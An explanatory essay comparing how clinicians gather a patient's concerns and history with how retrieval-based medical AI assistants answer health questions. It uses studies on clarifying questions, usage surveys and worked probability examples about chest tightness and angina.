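# What clinicians do in conversation that retrieval-based medical assistants do not

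## How a consultation works and how a retrieval-based assistant answers

A medical consultation is a conversation in which a clinician finds out why a patient has come, works out what may be wrong, and decides with the patient what to do. Many people now take the same problems to an AI assistant, often before they see a clinician. One common design, the retrieval-based assistant, searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language, then writes an answer from those passages.

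Suppose a 58-year-old woman types "why does my chest feel tight" into a search engine that puts an AI summary above its links. A few seconds later, she reads an accurate summary with a source for every line. It lists a strained muscle, acid reflux, anxiety, asthma, angina and a heart attack as possible causes, and advises her to call an ambulance if the pain is severe, spreads to her arm or jaw, or leaves her short of breath.

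When the same woman sees a family doctor, the doctor asks what has brought her in and whether she feels the tightness now (she does not), then lets her talk. She says it comes on when she carries shopping up the stairs, goes when she stops, and started three weeks ago. The doctor repeats this back and asks if there is anything else. She says she has been tired, then mentions that her brother had a heart attack in the spring, which is why she came this week. In five turns, before explaining anything, the doctor has learned that the tightness comes with effort and eases with rest. This is the textbook pattern of angina, a sign of narrowed arteries to the heart, and when it is new it needs prompt investigation.

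If she had typed all of this into the search box, the summary might well have put angina first too. She left it out because she did not know it mattered.

### The stages of a consultation

The patient is invented, but the doctor's moves come from the Calgary-Cambridge guide, a list of communication skills used to train doctors. Suzanne Kurtz and Jonathan Silverman published it in *Medical Education* in 1996. The *Calgary-Cambridge observation guide* on GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, lists its five tasks: initiating the session, gathering information, building the relationship, explaining and planning, and closing. *The Clinical Consultation*, from Ireland's health service (HSE), presents the guide in a way that is closer to how a visit runs. It places the physical examination between gathering information and explaining, and has the doctor build the relationship and keep the conversation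 in order throughout.

At the start of a consultation, the clinician tries to find out everything the patient wants to discuss before addressing any of it. In *Calgary Cambridge*, a list of skills reproduced on a training site for general practitioners, the clinician asks an open question, listens to the reply without interrupting or steering, and then checks for further problems ("so that's headaches and tiredness; anything else"). Only then do the two of them agree on what to cover. The first complaint a patient mentions may not be the one that worries them most, and a clinician who starts work on it straight away may never hear the rest.

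Gathering information includes history-taking, which means asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and circumstances. The clinician starts with open questions, so that the patient can tell the story in order and in their own words, and moves to closed questions as the possibilities narrow. The clinician also asks what vague words mean (the guide's example is "light-headed"), establishes dates, and sums up periodically so that the patient can correct mistakes. The clinician then needs the patient's own view of the problem, including what they think is causing it, what they fear, what help they were hoping for and how it affects their life. These answers matter for the next stage, because an explanation that ignores her brother's heart attack will not reassure a patient who is worried about it.

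When explaining and planning, the clinician has to give the right amount of information, make sure the patient understands it and arrive at a plan the patient accepts. Following the guide, the clinician first asks what the patient already knows, then explains in small pieces and checks understanding after each. The clinician offers plans as suggestions and choices, and the patient has a say in them. When closing the consultation, the clinician settles who does what next and provides safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes to watch for, when to expect improvement and where to seek help.

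The guide's third stage includes not giving "advice, information or reassurance prematurely". This matters for the woman at her keyboard because a search summary starts with information, skipping the first two stages of the consultation.

The guide is a curriculum, so it is evidence of what teachers think a good consultation contains. A hurried doctor may skip much of it, and even a careful one uses only some of the skills. Health Education England's *The Calgary Cambridge Guides*, a set of training slides, counts 71 skills and tells trainees not to worry, since no consultation uses them all.

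### From question to cited answer

These summaries are produced with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is meant to make answers more accurate and let readers trace them to their sources. An LLM relying only on its training data sometimes produces fluent but false statements, and giving it reliable documents makes that less likely.

Before anyone asks a question, the builders of a retrieval-based assistant split their documents into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs each. They run every passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a long list of numbers (a vector). The encoder has been trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

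1. The encoder turns the question into a vector *q* in the same way.
2. The system compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage and ranks the passages. A usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0 against one at (4, −3). Many systems also count matching keywords, and some have a slower model reorder the best few dozen passages.
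3. The software pastes the top passages into the LLM's input together with the question and an instruction to answer from them, and the LLM writes.
4. The LLM, or a separate matching step, attaches to each statement a link to the passage behind it.

Designs vary, but the basic version is answer = LLM(*question*, *R*(*question*)), where *R* stands for the passages that the search returns. The user's only input is the typed question. It does not include the stairs, the three weeks or the brother, so these details can't affect the ranking of passages or the answer. A 19-year-old student who took up weightlifting on Monday and types the same six words gets the same passages and, apart from some differences in phrasing, the same answer.

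A low relevance score can show that the library holds nothing on a topic, but the score can't show that the question lacks a necessary fact, because it measures only how well a passage matches the question's words. "Why does my chest feel tight" matches many good web pages, so they score highly despite the missing fact. Better documents do not solve this, since even an excellent page on chest tightness covers all the causes. Citations don't solve it either, because they let the woman check what a page says about angina but not whether she has it.

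An assistant can still ask questions, but asking is an extra step that someone has to build in or train the LLM to take.

### Search summaries, chatbots and interviewing systems

Products differ greatly in how far their builders have added that step, so "medical AI" is too broad a label for comparing them with doctors.

Search summaries such as Google's AI Overview come closest to the four steps with nothing added. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) entered 178 health queries into AI Overview and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Google returned a summary for 83% of searches over three days, and Perplexity answered every query. When a question was vague, the systems often chose one interpretation without checking what the person meant, and reading questions this literally causes its own errors. The Perplexity version tested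 used a 2024 model, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the current product.

General chatbots that can search, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, keep a conversation going. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the major change from web search, because people can ask, add context and correct course. This is a real gain, but in that description the user does the adding and correcting. The woman with the tight chest could mention the stairs in her second message, but she would have to think of it herself unless the chatbot asked a clarifying question, which is one it asks because the right answer to her question depends on something she has not said.

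Purpose-built interviewing systems, unlike retrieval-based assistants, are designed to have an LLM question patients through the stages of a consultation. The best-known example is Google's research system AMIE. It does much of what search summaries leave out, so a finding about AMIE is weak evidence about the assistant on somebody's phone, and vice versa. Software that asks patients questions predates LLMs. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points to symptom checkers and scripted medical chatbots, which offered rigid forms of interaction and could take little account of context.

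Retrieval and conversation combine easily. An assistant can ask a question, add the reply to its query and search again, so that the second search is for "chest tightness on climbing stairs, relieved by rest, age 58" and finds pages on angina. General chatbots have moved in this direction. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its GPT-5 models were more likely to ask follow-up questions and to browse the web for recent research. By June, OpenAI had also tested its models against physicians. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians compared these with the models' replies. GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, failed to seek needed context less often than the physicians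 did. Physicians who would question a patient closely in a clinic may not do so in writing, but the result still shows that chatbots sometimes ask for context.

An assistant can also learn about a person from their health data, without asking questions. In 2025, Wong and colleagues described retrieval from patients' own health records as a longer-term prospect, but it arrived within about a year. Copilot Health can combine data from wearable devices and records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers with material from health organisations and answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT, which lets US users connect medical records and Apple Health data (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

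The formula now takes the record as an input along with the question, so the 58-year-old and the 19-year-old no longer get the same answer. The record could supply much of a history, including past illnesses, medicines and test results, but not what nobody has written down, such as what happened on the stairs this morning. Records also go out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the person has stopped taking it, and asks users to say when something changes, so the patient again has to notice what is relevant.

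### How many people use them

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 40 million people used ChatGPT for health each day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. The company's weekly figure was more than 230 million in June and more than 300 million in July. The June announcement counts "health and wellness" questions and the July one "health-related" questions, so some of the increase may be due to the different definitions. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* reports over 50 million health questions a day, a total that includes both Copilot and the search engine Bing.

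Survey results are more consistent, at least for the United States. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June, and 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in February and March that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF poll, monthly use of chatbots for health was 29%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

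All of these figures surely undercount the use of search summaries, which people see without choosing to. In the KFF poll, 68% had looked for health information through a search engine, and Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reported that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, counting all subjects. None of these surveys measured the overlap, but search summaries, the simplest kind of retrieval-based assistant, may well have the largest audience for health questions.

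Much of this use does not call for a consultation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used software to classify more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. About 41% sought general information, such as how a drug works, and a further 12% were research or schoolwork. Finding and summarising a good passage is the right way to answer such questions. Another 11% were about symptoms and personal health worries, and 8% were about managing a condition. The researchers think the true share of personal questions is higher, because people often put a private worry in general terms. About one in seven conversations in these two personal groups concerned somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent, so an assistant that does not ask may not know who the patient is.

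The reasons people give for using chatbots are more closely tied to seeing a doctor. A quarter of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Cao and colleagues found the same mix in the four-week diaries of 25 patients, who used LLMs before, between and after appointments.

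A doctor can still ask the questions an assistant missed if the person later sees one. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice went on to see a doctor or other provider. The others, roughly one US adult in eight, did not, so no clinician followed up with the questions the assistant had missed.

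## Finding out what the person needs before answering

A patient's opening sentence seldom covers everything they came about. The review *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that people bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* notes that a question such as "What can I do for you today?" often draws out only one, and not always the main one. The Calgary-Cambridge guide teaches clinicians to search for further concerns. This is part of agenda-setting, which *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* describes as clinician and patient working together to "elicit, propose, and organize" the topics of the visit.

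British trainers sum up the patient's view of the problem as ICE, for ideas, concerns and expectations. *Ideas, concerns, expectations, and effects on life (ICEE) in GP consultations* (Edwards, Sellers and colleagues, 2023) added effects on daily life and collected examples of all four from recorded visits. "I think I may have torn a muscle in my shoulder" is an idea. "I don't want to have steroids and put on weight again" is a concern. A patient who wonders if the doctor might listen to their chest has an expectation, and a taxi driver who can drive only in pain describes an effect.

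### How doctors open in practice

Many doctors do little to find out what a patient needs before responding. In 1984, Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel published a study of 74 primary care visits. In about seven in ten of them, the doctor interrupted before the patient had finished saying what was wrong, after 18 seconds on average. Only one of the 52 interrupted patients got back to the rest of their concerns.

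Most of those doctors were still in training, and all worked in one inner-city practice. To see if experience helped, Marvel, Epstein and colleagues recorded 264 visits to 29 qualified family physicians for *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (1999). It helped a little. The physicians asked for the patient's concerns in 75% of visits, but patients finished their answer in only 28%, and the first redirection came after 23 seconds on average. Physicians usually redirected patients by asking a closed question too soon, such as "When does the chest pain come?" Letting patients finish would have added little time, since those who did finish took about six seconds longer than the rest. Patients raised a new concern near the end of 35% of the visits where the doctor had never asked for their concerns, against 15% where the doctor had.

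*Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) examined 112 visits at the Mayo Clinic and other practices, mostly in Minnesota. In 40 of them (36%), clinicians asked what the patient wanted to discuss. They did so more often in primary care (49%) than in specialist clinics (20%). They interrupted the patient's answer in 27 of those 40 visits, after a median of 11 seconds. Patients who were not interrupted finished in a median of six seconds.

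Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected in *Physicians Interrupting Patients* that if patients need six seconds and doctors wait 11, at least half had already finished speaking. But this assumes that the interrupted and uninterrupted patients were alike, and they probably weren't, because someone with a short answer finishes before the doctor has time to interrupt. Singh Ospina and colleagues suspect that many of the six-second statements came from patients who said they had no concerns, and they cite earlier work in which patients who could talk freely took 92 seconds on average. So the 11 seconds don't show how much the interrupted patients still had to say. The recordings also came from trials of decision aids for conditions such as osteoporosis and diabetes, where the doctor often knew the topic in advance and may have seen no need to ask, so 36% is probably too low for ordinary visits. Even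 so, the finding that clinicians often skip the question is firmer than the 11-second figure.

A small change of wording can help. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) had 20 family doctors each see four patients as usual. For later patients, they randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask after hearing the main complaint: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else". All 224 patients had listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers could count those left unaddressed.

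Asking about "something else" removed 78% of these unmet concerns compared with the doctors' usual practice. The researchers could not distinguish "anything else" from usual practice (p = 0.12), and neither question made visits longer. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". People tend to answer no to questions containing "any", according to UCLA Health's *'Some' difference in bedside manner reduces patients' unmet needs*, much as they do when a shop assistant asks if they need any help. The Calgary-Cambridge guide's sample phrase uses "anything else", and that question is still worth asking, because Marvel and colleagues found that patients voiced more concerns the more often doctors asked for them, including with "Anything else?" But "something" is probably the better choice, and software could use it every time.

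Doctors rarely ask about ideas, concerns and expectations either. In the 92 British consultations that Edwards and colleagues coded, GPs raised the patient's ideas in 18.5%, concerns in 18.5%, effects on the patient's life in 14% and expectations in 3%. At least one of the four came up in 90% of consultations, mainly because patients volunteered it. Patients were most likely to say what they expected once the GP had started planning treatment, perhaps because hearing the plan prompted them.

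Better openings have a weaker link to better results than textbooks imply. Patients who voiced ideas were more often very satisfied afterwards and those who voiced concerns less often, but both estimates are very imprecise. Robinson and colleagues (2015) list studies in which asking for all concerns at the start was associated with higher satisfaction and fewer new concerns late in the visit, but doctors who ask may also be better in other ways. The Heritage trial is stronger evidence because it assigned the questions at random, though it measured how many concerns were addressed rather than patients' health.

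An assistant therefore does not have to match the textbook doctor to do as well as a real one. But real doctors have one advantage unrelated to their skill, which is that a patient they cut off stays in the room for another ten minutes or so and can still mention a brother's heart attack while the doctor writes the prescription. Someone who reads a search summary and closes the tab has no later chance to add such a detail.

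### Taking a question at its word

A clinician can often spot a problem in the wording of a question before asking anything. The person may have assumed something false or asked for only part of what they need. Such questions are common. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a collection of health questions with physicians' replies, patients' posts include false assumptions about diagnoses and medicines, and some patients mention critical details only after several messages.

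Wong and colleagues designed their 178 queries to test how search assistants respond to such wording. Thirty-nine of them concerned 13 diagnoses that most of the medical literature treats as controversial. When the researchers typed only the name of the condition, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity mentioned the dispute every time they answered. When they typed "symptoms of" and the name, which assumes the disease exists, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. For one of the conditions, Schoenfeld's syndrome, the summary listed symptoms but omitted the controversy discussed in the pages it cited.

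The other 139 queries were about 28 medical procedures. The researchers asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the web pages behind the two answers using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the total number of different pages across them. Two lists of ten with three pages in common have a similarity of 3/17, or about 0.18. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, so a worried person mostly got different evidence from a hopeful person asking about the same procedure. The ranking step makes this likely, because a query containing the word "dangerous" has a vector closer to passages about danger.

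Answers to questions about complications were the worst. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's included how often complications happen. Only 6% and 10% included the procedure's benefits, which were left out even when the source stressed that they outweighed small risks. Someone who looks up the complications of a breast biopsy has probably just been told to have one and wants to know how worried to be. A list of complications without their frequencies can be accurate and still make a rare problem look as likely as a common one.

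The researchers wrote the queries to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages are not error rates for everyday searches. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and people checked samples and settled doubtful cases. The systems date from 2024–25, and newer ones may do better. The explanation, that the systems answer the literal question and miss the reason for asking it, should hold for longer. One more sentence about the dispute, or about how rare a complication is, would have fixed most of these answers without an extra turn in the conversation. Clarifying questions are for what the assistant cannot work out from the wording, such as the person's age, their other illnesses or what happened on the stairs.

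### An assistant trained to ask

Google has tested an assistant that asks users for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 163 people brought their own health questions. They built the assistant, called "Wayfinding AI", from an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using instructions and further training, and revised it after each study.

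In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other had to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. One participant liked that "it wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

The second study went less smoothly. It tested a newer version that answered and asked questions in the same message, and only one participant in ten replied directly to the questions. The others changed the subject or asked for more about something in the answer. Some hadn't noticed the questions, because their position varied and they came at the end or in the middle of long replies that people skimmed. Others noticed them but didn't think they were meant to answer them. "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about," said one. People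 also said they valued the long answers, even though the length made the questions easier to miss.

The team then split the screen, putting the questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a second column beside it. In the final study, 130 people used this version of the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. Participants could upload their conversations, and 119 did so for the Wayfinding AI and 112 for the ordinary model. In these conversations, the Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, and the ordinary model did so in 8%. The ordinary model asked no question of any kind in 90.1% of its first replies.

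People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goal. They also had longer conversations with it when they asked about the cause of a symptom, about five turns compared with three. Conversation length did not clearly differ for other questions, such as how a diet works, which fits the idea that clarifying questions are mainly useful for personal problems.

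Although participants had just called the assistant that asked questions more helpful, the results were surprisingly neutral when they compared it directly with the other assistant on ease of use, efficiency and which they would choose next time. A company that tracks whether users come back might therefore see no reason to add the questions.

The study also can't show that the questions caused the higher ratings, because the layout changed along with the model. The second column alone may have made the answers easier to use. A fairer comparison would have used four groups instead of two, to test both models in both layouts. The ratings also didn't show whether the advice was any better. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply telling an LLM to ask clarifying questions made its performance worse, so more questions do not guarantee a more accurate answer.

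### Why models answer first

The ordinary model's failure to ask questions is probably due in part to its training. Developers shape an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more candidates for the next reply in a conversation. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply that ranks highly.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) includes the question "What should I take for a headache?" One candidate reply names two common painkillers and warns about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy. Another asks what other medicines the person takes and whether they have any long-term illness. A rater comparing the two finds information only in the first, because the benefit of asking would show up two messages later, after the rater has moved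 on. Raters have the same trouble with physicians' forum replies that consist only of questions. They also tend to be impressed by longer replies, which gives the first reply a further advantage.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed this explanation and tried a remedy. They let the conversation run on before scoring the first reply. Suppose *k* kinds of people type the same words, and person *i* needs answer *yᵢ*. If the model asks a question, a simulated user of each kind responds, and the model gives each one a final answer *ŷᵢ*. The score is the share of people who end up with the right answer:

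score = (1/*k*) × (number of people for whom *ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*)

A direct reply gives everyone the same answer, so if the headache question comes from three kinds of people who each need different advice, it can be right for only one of them and scores 1/3. A clarifying question scores 1 if the model then gives all three the right advice, and 2/3 if it gets one of them wrong. If all three need the same advice, a good direct reply also scores 1. The researchers chose the direct reply when scores tied, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

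This scoring improved the final answers of three small open models by 4–5% in F1 compared with the usual single-reply ratings. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the needed answers it gives. The models also became about 3% more accurate at judging when a question was necessary.

The experiment used factual search queries with short answers, not health questions, and GPT-4 simulated the users, who never abandoned the conversation. It shows that scoring later turns can teach a model to ask questions. The researchers only "speculate" that single-reply ratings are why commercial assistants answer first, and the experiment does not establish this. The guess is plausible, and it is encouraging because a habit learned in training should respond to different training.

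### Whether newer assistants ask more

Models do seem to ask more. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than physicians writing replies did, but OpenAI sells the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check and is less favorable to the models.

In July 2026, researchers sent ChatGPT a message from an imagined patient who was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. The reply listed the symptoms of food poisoning, advised small sips of fluid and bland food such as toast, and gave seven reasons to seek urgent care. It ended with four questions, one of which covered age and major medical conditions. In the researchers' scenario, the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous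 build-up of acid in the blood. The last of the seven warnings did tell people with significant underlying conditions to get care that day. But a sick person who stopped reading after the food advice would miss both that warning and the question about medical conditions, and Google's second study suggests that many people would stop there or skim past the rest.

In the main test, the researchers ran models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four such cases. Eight of the 12 first replies included three or more questions relevant to how urgent the problem was. In Google's 2025 study, only 8% of the ordinary model's first replies included any clarifying question. The cases and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Nine of the 12 replies from the newer models also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything, often in the same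 message as the questions.

The exception was a patient who typed "chest hurt". All three models opened with emergency warning signs and asked questions, so the woman with the tight chest might now fare better with a chatbot than she did with the search summary. Models were more likely to start with self-care when the complaint sounded harmless. When a patient reported a sore calf that they had "maybe pulled", all three recommended rest, ice and painkillers before asking about the risk of a blood clot. The patient had just had a long car ride and was taking hormonal contraception, both of which raise that risk.

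A short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change urgency before giving advice cut the number of advice-first replies from nine to zero, but it improved the content of the questions much less. In a second set of runs, an LLM played the patient and revealed facts only when asked. The calf patient revealed the car ride in all six runs. The vomiting patient revealed having diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until the script had the patient mention the skipped insulin. At that point every model recognised the danger, so the models had the medical knowledge but had lacked the fact they needed to apply it.

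Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their study, which ran four cases once each, is only a demonstration. They did not test doctors on the same messages or include truly harmless cases, where advice about toast would have been fine. The people who scored the replies knew which ones had been produced with the instruction.

Larger tests suggest why models miss the decisive fact even when they ask questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash problems that lacked one to four necessary facts. In the logic problems, the models judged fewer than 1% of the incomplete problems complete, but they were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They also often stopped asking before the answer was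 settled.

A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, such runs came within five percentage points of runs that began well. Models also often gathered more of the information they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once, presumably because each reply can guide the next question. These tests used puzzles with exact solutions, and a patient's story is messier, but the results still favour a doctor's habit of asking a little at a time over putting four questions at the end of a long message.

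Asking more questions does little to ensure that a model asks the right ones. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the questions that models produced with those that physicians thought a case needed, about five per case. When Claude Sonnet could choose how many to ask, it produced about ten and covered 59% of the physicians' questions, weighted by importance. Requiring 20 questions raised coverage to 64%. Adding a knowledge graph, a map of how symptoms and diseases connect, raised it to between 72% and 77%, but the model still asked 20 questions, and few people with a headache will answer that many to supply four useful facts.

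### When a question is worth asking

Each question takes effort to answer, and some people will leave instead. Hypothetically, suppose 1,000 people bring a personal health problem to an assistant, and answering at once gives 200 of them (20%) bad advice. Suppose also that asking first halves the error rate to 10%, but 8% of people leave before they get an answer. The 10-point improvement is plausible, since missing information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 points in *MedClarify* (2026). With asking first, 80 people leave and 92 of the 920 who stay get bad advice. If leaving is as bad as getting bad advice, that makes 172 bad outcomes, 28 fewer than answering at once.

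It stops winning when too many people leave. Write *a* for the error rate when answering at once, *b* for the error rate after asking and *L* for the share who leave. Asking first gives *L* + (1 − *L*)*b* bad outcomes per person, and this equals *a* when

*L* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 11%

The threshold depends heavily on the kind of question. If someone wants to know how a drug works, an immediate answer might be wrong 2% of the time, and asking a question first might reduce that to 1%. Asking then stops helping once about 1% of people leave, so the assistant should answer immediately. About two in five of the Copilot conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues classified were requests for this kind of general information, and an assistant that asked questions first in all of them would mostly annoy people.

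Counting everyone who leaves as a bad outcome overstates the harm, because some will call a doctor or get better on their own. If leaving is only half as bad as getting bad advice, asking first is better as long as fewer than 25% leave. If those who leave do no worse on average than people who get an immediate answer, asking first is better however many leave. The main worry is that someone will leave during an emergency, which is a good reason to put a one-line warning about when to call an ambulance before the first question.

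An assistant can also answer and ask in the same message, as most of the newer models do. Everyone then gets an answer, but only those who reply to the question get the better advice. Reply rates differed widely between Google's small studies. In the first, nine of ten people answered at least one question from the version that gave its answer straight away. In the second, where the answers were long and the questions were easy to miss, one in ten did.

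| What the assistant does | Bad outcomes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 200 |
| Answers and asks, 1 in 10 reply | 190 |
| Asks first, 8% leave | 172 |
| Answers and asks, 9 in 10 reply | 110 |

With these numbers, answering and asking together works better than asking first if more than 28% of people reply. The participants were in hour-long sessions with a researcher watching, so reply rates at home may well be lower. The calculation also assumes that the first answer does no lasting harm, but someone who has just read that they probably have food poisoning may be less inclined to mention their diabetes. A short first answer followed by one question that is hard to miss would help with both problems.

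## Taking a medical history

After learning why a patient has come, a clinician has to work out what is wrong, and much of the evidence is in the patient's memory. According to *MedClarify*, patients typically report their main symptom but often leave out when it began, what was going on at the time, their past illnesses and the medicines they take.

### From open questions to closed ones

The doctor begins with an open question because neither the doctor nor the patient yet knows which details matter. A closed question, such as "Is it worse after meals?", can only confirm or rule out something the doctor has already thought of. If the doctor lets a woman with a tight chest tell the story her own way, for example, she might mention the stairs.

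The doctor then asks for details about the symptom. Medical students learn a checklist for this, often under the mnemonic SOCRATES: site, onset, character, radiation (where a pain spreads), associated symptoms, timing, exacerbating and relieving factors, and severity. The checklist covers these items because different diseases tend to produce different answers.

| Question | Answer that fits angina | Answer that fits something else |
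|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Across the middle of the chest | One spot she can put a finger on (muscle or rib) |
| What does it feel like? | Pressure or tightness | Burning (acid reflux) |
| What brings it on? | Stairs, hurrying, cold air | Twisting or lifting (muscle), lying down after a meal (reflux) |
| How long does it last? | A few minutes, easing with rest | All day (muscle or anxiety) |

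Any one of these answers can mislead, since some people with angina do describe burning, so the doctor asks several.

The doctor also asks about warning signs, which are symptoms that would change what the doctor does that day. For chest tightness, these include pain at rest, pain that lasts more than about 15 minutes, sweating and fainting. Most patients who see a family doctor will say no to all of them. The doctor asks anyway because the questions are quick and mistaking a heart attack for indigestion could be fatal.

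The rest of the history covers the patient's background. *Improving Clerkship to Enhance Patients’ Quality of care (ICEPACQ)*, a study of gynaecology records, lists the usual headings, including past medical and surgical history, family history, social history and a review of the body's other systems. Doctors also ask about medicines, because some cause symptoms and because the answer can reveal mistakes in other answers. For example, a patient whose tablets have kept her blood pressure normal for years may say she has never had high blood pressure, but list those tablets when asked what she takes.

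Software can work through headings like these. *From Passive to Proactive* (2025) describes a system that interviews patients before an appointment. In its example, the system opened broadly, asked about the nature and timing of the pain, screened for associated symptoms and then asked about past illnesses. Physicians rated its notes above 4.45 out of 5 on every measure, and highest (4.69) for past history. Doctors' own notes are a modest standard, because *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* cites repeated findings that what physicians write down differs from what patients report, and that computerised histories are more consistent. A good interviewer also has to choose each question based on everything the patient has said, which is harder than covering the headings.

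### How often the history gives the diagnosis

Medical writers often say that most diagnoses can be made from the history alone. The AMIE paper, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, mentions a belief that the share is 60–80% in some settings, and the gynaecology study puts it at 70–90%. The best-known evidence is old and based on few patients.

In 1975, John Hampton and colleagues reported on 80 British outpatients. The history accounted for 66 of the diagnoses (82.5%), and the physical examination and laboratory tests for seven each (8.75%) (Benseñor, 2003, *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*). In 1992, Peterson and colleagues studied 80 outpatients in the United States. The history led to the final diagnosis in 76%, the examination in 12% and laboratory tests in about 10%, according to *Clinical Skill*, which also cites an Indian study that put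 the history's share at 79%.

Hampton studied only 80 patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 89%. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* points out that Hampton's doctors had also read the referral letter. This is a bigger problem, because another doctor had already questioned the patient and written down what seemed important, and the 82.5% partly reflects that doctor's work.

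Larger studies found that the history settled a smaller share of diagnoses. In Sandler's 1979 study of 630 patients, the history was decisive in 56% of diagnoses. In a study by Leuppi and colleagues of 243 patients with chest symptoms, the diagnosis was correct after the history in only 41%, and examining the patient did not improve on that. This figure is half of Hampton's and is the most relevant to the woman with the tight chest. Questions can make angina likely, but confirming it usually requires tests.

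All of these patients could also answer questions. *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* accepts the classic figures for stable, awake patients but warns that they are harder to apply to people who are too ill to talk. Among patients who can answer questions, the history therefore probably gives the diagnosis in two-fifths to four-fifths of cases, depending heavily on the complaint. Not asking gives up a lot of diagnostic information even at the low end of that range.

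### What an answer is worth

A short calculation shows how much a single answer can change. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that 10% of people who complain of a tight chest have angina. The doctor asks whether the tightness comes on with effort and goes with rest. Among people with angina, 80% say yes, and among the others 20% do. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio of a yes, which is 4. Bayes' rule then says:

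odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 0.44, which converts back to a probability of 31% (0.44 / 1.44). The doctor next asks about medicines, and the woman says she takes tablets for high blood pressure. If 60% of people with angina take them and 20% of the others do, this answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise to 1.33 and the probability to 57%.

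The same figures applied to 1,000 people with a tight chest look like this:

| Comes on with effort? | Takes blood pressure tablets? | People | With angina | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 84 | 48 | 57% |
| Yes | No | 176 | 32 | 18% |
| No | Yes | 156 | 12 | 8% |
| No | No | 584 | 8 | 1% |

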